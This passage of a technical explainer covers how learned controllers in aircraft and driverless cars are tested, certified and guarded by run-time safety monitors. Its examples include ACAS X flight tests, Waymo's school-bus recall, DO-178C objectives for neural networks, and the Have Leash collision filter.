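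These flights could not have measured the risk of collision. In the US encounter model, 0.30% of encounters end in a near mid-air collision when neither aircraft has a collision avoidance system. If the 279 encounters had been random draws from that model, aircraft without any system would have had a 43% chance of completing them all without a near mid-air collision. The encounters weren't random, because the crews had to keep a safe distance at all times. The most dangerous encounters were therefore tested only in simulation, and the flights were useful mainly for making that simulation more accurate.

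In the nine-month operational evaluation that followed, airline pilots flew with ACAS Xa across the United States in unscripted traffic. The evaluation led to changes in the traffic alerts, which point out a nearby aircraft without advising a manoeuvre, and in the software that tracks other aircraft. Poorly timed alerts happen often enough for a trial of this length to reveal them, but collisions are too rare. By Katz and colleagues' figures, jet transports worldwide fly about 75 million hours a year and have one mid-air collision in 650 million hours, or one every eight or nine years.

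Developers continue to collect data after a system enters service. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they advise a manoeuvre, and regulators and researchers analyse these messages. The TCAS records showed where its alerts clashed with how air traffic controllers organise the airspace, and the designers of ACAS X used these records to remove many unwanted alerts.

When Hobbs and colleagues flew a learned controller on a satellite, the simulation usually agreed with the flight measurements to within 5 degrees. This agreement shows how well the simulator reproduced the satellite's motion, but not how well the team could have predicted the conditions in orbit.

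### How developers validate a simulator

To validate a simulator, developers record the machine's commands and movements in a real test. They then give the simulator the same starting state and commands, and compare the simulated movements with the recorded ones. The recorded commands isolate the plant model from the rest of the loop, much as recorded inputs isolate one part in back-to-back testing. Once the movements agree, developers also run the closed loop.

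They also have to keep some recordings aside, because a simulator adjusted to fit a set of data can match it for the wrong reason. Suppose the brakes on the real version of the invented car respond after 0.2 seconds and then slow it at 8 m/s². From 25 m/s, it stops after 44.1 metres. A developer whose simulator has no delay can match this distance by lowering the deceleration to about 7.1 m/s². From 10 m/s, however, the real car needs 8.25 metres and the simulated one only 7.05. Further tests from 25 m/s would not expose the mistake if the developer compared only stopping distances. Comparing the speeds every tenth of a second would, because the real car does not slow down during the first 0.2 seconds.

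The accuracy a simulator needs depends on the safety margin. The real car stops 0.9 metres short of its 45-metre limit, so a simulator that may be wrong by 2 metres cannot show whether the car meets the requirement. Comparing simulated results with recorded tests also checks the simulator only under the conditions of those tests. Flight crews do not deliberately create near mid-air collisions, so developers have to assume that a simulator that is accurate at safe distances is also accurate at dangerous ones.

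Developers must validate the scenarios separately from the plant. Kochenderfer and colleagues did this for their encounter model by comparing it with the radar data on features they had not built into it. Katz and colleagues note that there may be too little data to build an accurate encounter model for new types of aircraft. Developers then rely on expert judgement, and they cannot check the model against real traffic until the aircraft are flying.

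### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities. In Texas, as elsewhere in the country, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped for these buses.

Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. Its cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the stop arm was still out. The feature had not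 caused this behaviour before the release.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case of one of its vehicles driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

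The recall report shows that a serious fault passed Waymo's release process, but it does not describe the tests or explain why they missed it. The tests may have contained no such encounter, or too few, or simulated buses that behaved differently from real ones. Too few tests could easily miss a fault this rare. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At 2,000 a week, the cars would have had about 14,000 encounters in the seven weeks that produced the 12 citations, or roughly one citation per 1,200 encounters. If the fault appeared at that rate in tests, 300 random school-bus scenarios would miss it 78% of the time. The real failure rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation.

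The report also doesn't specify how much of the driving decision is learned. Automated cars commonly use trained networks to predict how other road users will move, but Waymo does not say whether it changed a network. The feature for avoiding obstruction may be an ordinary rule. The case is therefore evidence about automated driving software in general. It shows that changing one component can make an older one unsafe, and that tests of either component alone may not reveal the problem.

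Incidents continued after the fix. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 23 by late January, some of them after the recall. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta incidents happened before the August release, Waymo's explanation cannot account for them.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. The board has not determined the cause. A simulation in which the assistant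 always answers correctly could not have produced this failure, just as simulations in which pilots always obey TCAS cannot produce the Überlingen collision.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix for school bus incidents had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, and adds that Waymo reports no citations since March.

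The later incidents show that a fix which had passed Waymo's validation did not end the problem, but the failure rate per encounter could still have fallen sharply. Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but that period is almost a year long, while the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it. Calculating the change in the rate would require the number of school-bus encounters in each period.

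A good overall record can hide such a problem. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it is an average over all driving, so it is weak evidence of how the cars behave beside a stopped school bus.

Developers may also need road data to learn which details of a scenario matter. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo met with the Austin district in December, after installing the fix, to review data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". They also describe a major power failure in San Francisco that month, when traffic lights went out and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic. Simulating one car at a junction with failed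 traffic lights would not show what happens when a whole fleet meets the same problem at once.

### When road data lack detail

Even data from real road use can mislead an assessor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine what happens when a record shows that software failed but not how. Their example is a safety monitor that either allows the main controller's next action or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous action (a missed danger).

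The analysis uses conservative Bayesian inference, which bases its conclusion on the least favourable prior beliefs that fit the assessor's evidence. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails in at most 1.09 of every 10 billion decisions. After about 900 billion decisions without a failure, the assessor has 95% confidence in an upper limit on the failure rate. The monitor then fails once. The table shows how many more failure-free decisions would restore the 95% confidence.

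| What the assessor knows | Further clean decisions needed |
|---|---|
| A failure occurred, but not which type | About $10^{10}$ |
| The type of failure, and that each type has a probability of at least $10^{-15}$ | About $10^{13}$ |
| The type of failure, but a minimum only for the two probabilities combined | No number is enough |

To recover the confidence lost after a failure, the assessor needs only about 1% more evidence than before the failure if the data are unlabelled, but if they are labelled, the assessor needs over ten times as much or can never recover it.

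A monitor with a low total failure rate might fail almost entirely through false alarms. A good monitor of this kind would miss a danger only once in $10^{15}$ decisions, so a failure labelled as a missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never misses a danger, then under the least favourable beliefs a single miss reduces confidence to zero. An unlabelled failure is much weaker evidence because it might have been a false alarm. An assessor who tries to be cautious with unlabelled data can therefore ask for only a thousandth of the evidence needed.

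The labels make no difference when the record contains no failures. Salako and Muhammad describe their reliability targets as illustrative and do not tie them to accident rates. "Fidelity" in their paper means the detail in the failure records, not the accuracy of a simulator. The calculation assumes that decisions are independent. When they allow for doubt about independence, confidence rises at first as the failure-free record grows but eventually falls, because a long period of easy driving could also explain a very long run without failures.

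Labelling failures can require a simulation. If a monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, the record does not show whether braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Waymo made a similar reconstruction after one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes the company's statement that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Unlike the car's measured speeds, the 14 mph figure comes from a model and is only as reliable as that model.

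The school-bus incidents also need to be labeled by cause. Waymo's recall addressed a fault that makes a car pull away because it calculates that it is blocking the bus. A car that drives on after a wrong answer from a remote assistant has a different problem. If both kinds of incident are counted together, readers can't tell from the total whether the recalled fault is still there.

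## What certification rules accept and what developers add to testing

Aviation regulators have to decide whether to approve a system before it has any record in service, so they accept certain methods, called means of compliance, for showing that it meets a requirement. The main one for airborne software is DO-178C.

### DO-178C and DO-331

DO-178C assigns software to one of five levels based on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A covers catastrophic effects, Level B hazardous ones, Level C major ones and Level D minor ones. Level E covers software whose failure would not affect safety. Level D is the lowest level at which developers have objectives to meet.

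From Level D upwards, developers write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and test the software against them. Normal-range tests use inputs expected in normal operation, while robustness tests use abnormal ones, such as a sensor reading outside its permitted range. A reviewer then checks that every requirement has a test.

From Level C upwards, developers also write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code. They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise, which the standard calls structural coverage. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if an aircraft is below 500 feet and descending. At Level C, the tests must run every statement, and a single test with the aircraft descending through 400 feet does this. At Level B, each decision must also come out both true and false, so the developer adds a test in which the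 alarm stays silent. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: low and descending, low and climbing, and high and descending.

Dmitriev and colleagues went through the standard's objectives for a network whose weights stay fixed after training. The table summarises their main findings.

| Objective | Lowest level | Can a trained network meet it? |
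|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | D | Yes, because people write them as ordinary text |
| The code meets those requirements for normal and abnormal inputs | D | Yes, by testing |
| The code works on the target computer | D | Yes, by hardware tests |
| Every high-level requirement has a test | D | Yes, by review |
| Developers can trace low-level requirements to high-level ones | C | No, because nobody can map weights to functions |
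| Tests cover the low-level requirements | C | No, for the same reason |
| Tests cover the code's structure | C | Yes, but the result says little about the network |

To apply the objectives, Dmitriev and colleagues first had to decide how to classify a trained network under the standard. Developers could store the weights in a parameter file, as they would a configuration table, but they would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. The team considers this impossible for a large network, so it treats the network as a design model under DO-331, the supplement on model-based development. A design model replaces the low-level requirements, and programmers write the code from it.

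Under DO-331, developers can run the model on test cases and count the results towards most of the objectives for checking low-level requirements, provided they show that the test cases are correct and complete. Running a neural network does not link its weights to requirements or show which behaviour remains untested, so the problems of traceability and coverage remain.

Treating the network as a requirement also means that code that accurately copies a faulty network, such as the one in the hypothetical braking car, meets its low-level requirements. Only a test against the high-level requirement to stop within 45 metres could reveal the fault.

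In Dmitriev and colleagues' tables, 9 of the 43 verification objectives apply at Level D, and none of the 9 concerns low-level requirements. They conclude that a network can meet every objective that applies at this level. This gives little reason to expect success at higher levels, because Level D leaves out the objectives that the network would fail.

### A runway sign reader at Level D

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, then applied this approach to a hypothetical runway sign classifier. A network finds signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and ordinary text-recognition software reads them. The classifier is a perception function and does not steer the aircraft.

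The required level depends on what the aircraft does with the network's output. In the version the team assessed, the system reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, so a failure has only a minor effect and Level D applies. The team assigns Level C if the system can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign. The network would need Level B or A in an autonomous aircraft that navigates by the signs.

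The network had to find at least 95% of signs in normal light and clear visibility. The team took images of four airports from a flight simulator and kept 500, about 150 of them for testing. They added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos. The robustness tests used dark or hazy scenes and objects that had writing on them but were not signs. The network found more than 99% of signs in the combined real and simulated test images.

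The 50 real images alone could not have shown that the network met the 95% requirement. Even if the network found the sign in all of them, and each image counted as an independent test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate would be 5.8%, above the permitted 5%. The team also kept adding training data until the network did well enough on the test set, so the test set was not independent of the network's development.

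The robustness tests counted a missed sign in poor visibility as a pass, because the network was not required to work in such conditions. A network that never found a sign in the dark would have passed all the dark scenes. This pass rule is reasonable if the pilot is watching for signs, but it would be dangerous if the aircraft relied on the network to brake.

The team addressed 8 of the 11 development and verification objectives they listed. They left out the other 3, including tests on the target computer, because networks raise no special difficulty there. They also left closed-loop scenario tests to future work. The study supports the claim that developers can meet Level D for an advisory network, but it provides little evidence about controllers.

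For Levels A to C, Dmitriev and colleagues list possible remedies that still need evaluation, including running a second, dissimilar system alongside the network and measuring neuron coverage. Other studies have found neuron coverage to be a poor guide to failures.

### European rules in preparation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing guidance for machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist a person and systems that work with a person as a team. EASA offers the paper as provisional guidance for applicants until formal rules exist.

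Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for companies that build aircraft or aircraft equipment, summarise its objectives in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Developers have to show that their data represent the intended operating conditions without critical gaps. They measure the network's performance on independent data and check that it tolerates noise, small changes to its inputs and adverse conditions. They also have to show that converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer does not degrade it, and back-to-back tests can help show this.

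One objective requires a numerical bound on how well the network generalises to new inputs. Such bounds usually limit the average error on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the data, so they support only a statistical claim.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained on labelled examples before use, and none at Level A or B. These limits exclude controllers trained by reinforcement learning, such as the one that turned a satellite in orbit, and any controller whose failure could be catastrophic.

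On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on trustworthiness written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they made their data representative and whether their validation covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". The paper doesn't specify a number of edge cases or an acceptable failure rate, so applicants still have to agree with the regulator on how much testing is enough.

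The rules were still unfinished in autumn 2026. Ryan reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) had reported plans for a second proposal in 2026, but the proposal had not appeared by September. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems.

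Industry is writing a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, to accompany the rules. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target date. The first SAE ballot on the draft had drawn about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The first issue covers only supervised learning with fixed weights, up to Level C. A report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

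In the meantime, applicants can seek approval under conditions that EASA sets for each project. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that an EASA manager expected that a system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026. EASA's September paper does not mention such an approval.

### The FAA and the UN

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual projects instead of general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, in which a small network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm and falls under Level D. Collins described the network's operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, which records how the company may show compliance but does not permit it to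 install the system.

The FAA also has doubts about ED-324. It objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. It wants evidence on six characteristics of the trained model:

- how closely its output agrees with the expected output
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating conditions
- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its output
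- how much its output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

This would give test results more weight than a record of good development practice. But all six characteristics are open-loop, so developers would need closed-loop tests as well.

UN rules for automated cars combine several kinds of test. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane without constant driver supervision. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety analysis, and the car has to pass tests on a track and on public roads. Manufacturers may use simulation for situations that are hard to stage, but must show that the simulator agrees with physical tests. Track tests can expose errors in the simulator, and road tests can expose situations that the simulations and track tests left out. Later UN guidelines add monitoring and reporting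 once the cars are in use.

### Moving the safety argument to a monitor

If tests and rules cannot establish that a network is safe, developers can limit the harm it can do. In run-time assurance, a simpler component monitors the learned controller and takes over when the controller is about to break a limit.

Suppose the invented braking car has such a monitor. Before passing on each command, the monitor checks whether the car could still stop within 45 metres by braking fully from the next step onwards. The car starts at 24.35 m/s, and the network stops braking after 9.1 metres, at 21.15 m/s. The monitor lets the car coast for 0.3 seconds, to 15.4 metres. Coasting for another 0.1 seconds would leave too little room to stop, so the monitor brakes. The speed falls to 20.35 m/s, outside the faulty band, and the network starts braking again. The car stops after 43.4 metres.

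The monitor would work with any network. The car starts in a state from which it can stop in time, and the monitor blocks every command that would leave it unable to do so. Developers no longer need to know what the network does at each speed, but the safety argument depends on the monitor, the sensors and the brakes.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, plan this arrangement for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A network trained by reinforcement learning flies an aircraft into formation beside another, which a human pilot flies. The design has three layers of protection:

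1. A filter adjusts the network's commands to prevent a collision and keep the aircraft inside the test area.
2. An envelope monitor switches the experimental system off if a quantity such as speed, roll rate or load exceeds its limit.
3. A safety pilot on board can take control at any time.

The filter stays as close as possible to what the network wants. If the network requests command $u_{\text{des}}$, the filter solves

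$$\min_u \; \lVert u_{\text{des}} - u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $h$ measures how far the state $x$ is inside the safe set, $\dot h$ is its rate of change, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The condition lets the margin shrink while it is large, but not once it reaches zero.

In a simplified case, the lead aircraft flies straight at constant speed and the other approaches from behind. Let $d$ be the distance between them, $d_{\min}$ the minimum permitted distance, $v$ the closing speed and $a$ the strongest braking that is always available. Distance alone is a poor measure of safety, because an aircraft at the minimum distance may be closing too fast to stop. The margin therefore includes the distance needed to brake:

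$$h = d - d_{\min} - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With $\alpha(h) = kh$, the filter's condition becomes

$$u \ge a\left(1 - \frac{kh}{v}\right),$$

where $u$ is the braking command. Take $v = 30$ m/s, $a = 5$ m/s² and $k = 0.5$ per second. With a margin of 60 metres, the filter requires no braking. At 30 metres it requires 2.5 m/s², and at zero it requires the full 5. If the network requests 1 m/s² with 30 metres to spare, the filter raises this to 2.5, but it passes on a request for 3 unchanged.

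### What developers must show about the monitor

A developer has to prove that every state in the safe set has an available command that keeps the machine in the set. The proof depends on the plant model. On a wet road where full braking gives only 6 m/s², the invented car needs 52 metres to stop from 25 m/s, and no monitor could prevent a crash. At lower speeds the car could still stop in time, but a monitor designed for 8 m/s² might brake too late. In Have Leash, the proof also depends on the lead aircraft's pilot flying a planned manoeuvre with only limited deviations.

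The monitor must also receive correct inputs in time. The collision filter needs the position of both aircraft, so losing satellite navigation or the data link could disable the filter just when the network lacks the same information. The equations above assume continuous control, so a real filter needs extra margin for the time between decisions, as the highway rule did.

If the lead aircraft is on one side and the edge of the test area is on the other, there may be no command that satisfies both the collision avoidance limit and the area limit. Hobbs and colleagues plan to test the two limits separately and then together. They also require the filter to act within the envelope monitor's limits, since otherwise the monitor could switch the system off during an avoidance manoeuvre.

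An intervention can itself cause harm, so the team's list of hazards includes a manoeuvre violent enough to injure the pilot or damage the aircraft. To find such cases, the team uses Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of examining how a system's parts control one another. For each command, analysts ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or apply it for the wrong length of time. For example, the filter may cause a collision by withholding a turn or surprise the lead pilot by making an unnecessary one. The analysis produces requirements and test cases, but it does not show that the finished filter meets them.

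Some of the planned flights use a scripted controller instead of the network, because a script can be written to fly towards a limit. A well-trained network may seldom come near one, which would leave the filter largely untested. The team would also use a simulated lead aircraft before flying two real aircraft.

A monitor can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the monitor has to intervene once in every 100 flight hours and fails in one of every 100,000 interventions. An unsafe event then occurs about once in 10 million flight hours. Demonstrating that rate directly, with 95% confidence, takes 30 million flight hours without a failure. Demonstrating the monitor's failure rate with the same confidence takes 300,000 successful interventions, which a developer can simulate, plus enough flying to measure how often the monitor has to intervene. But the simulated situations have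 to resemble those the network creates in flight.

It is less clear how a monitor affects certification. A monitor would make approval easier if it allowed the network a lower assurance level, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction merely because a network is part of a larger system. The FAA did not grant Collins a reduction either. An applicant would have to show that the monitor reduces the effect of a network failure.

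### Operating limits, human takeover and monitoring in service

Developers can also make a safety claim easier to support by narrowing it to exclude conditions for which they have too little evidence. The Have Leash flights take place by day, in clear weather, between set altitudes and with no other traffic nearby. For the invented car, a limit of 23 m/s on wet roads would reduce its stopping distance to 44 metres.

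An operating limit works only if a person or system detects when conditions exceed it. The Have Leash plan relies on pilots and ground crew to do this, but an unmanned aircraft would need an automatic check. Altitude is easy to check automatically, but an unfamiliar kind of camera image is hard to detect. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest recording the range of each neuron's output on normal inputs and raising an alarm if a value falls outside it, but say the method needs further evaluation.

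Human takeover has similar weaknesses. Hobbs and colleagues note that a safety pilot may be distracted, overloaded, disoriented or unconscious from high acceleration. The envelope monitor leaves the pilot some room to recover by keeping the experiment well within what the aircraft can withstand. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and asks applicants whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Remote assistance is also a human safeguard, and a remote assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus.

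Once a system is in service, EASA expects the operator to look for declining performance, changes in the input data and unexpected behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the system should record enough data for accident investigators. If the developer changes the computer that runs the network, an impact analysis has to determine which parts of the original evidence still hold.

A monitor's log can help detect an increase in risk after a network is retrained, because interventions are much more common than accidents. If the monitor had to intervene every 50 flight hours instead of every 100, the calculated risk would double. Over 1,000 flight hours, the log would show about 20 interventions instead of 10, probably long before anyone was hurt.
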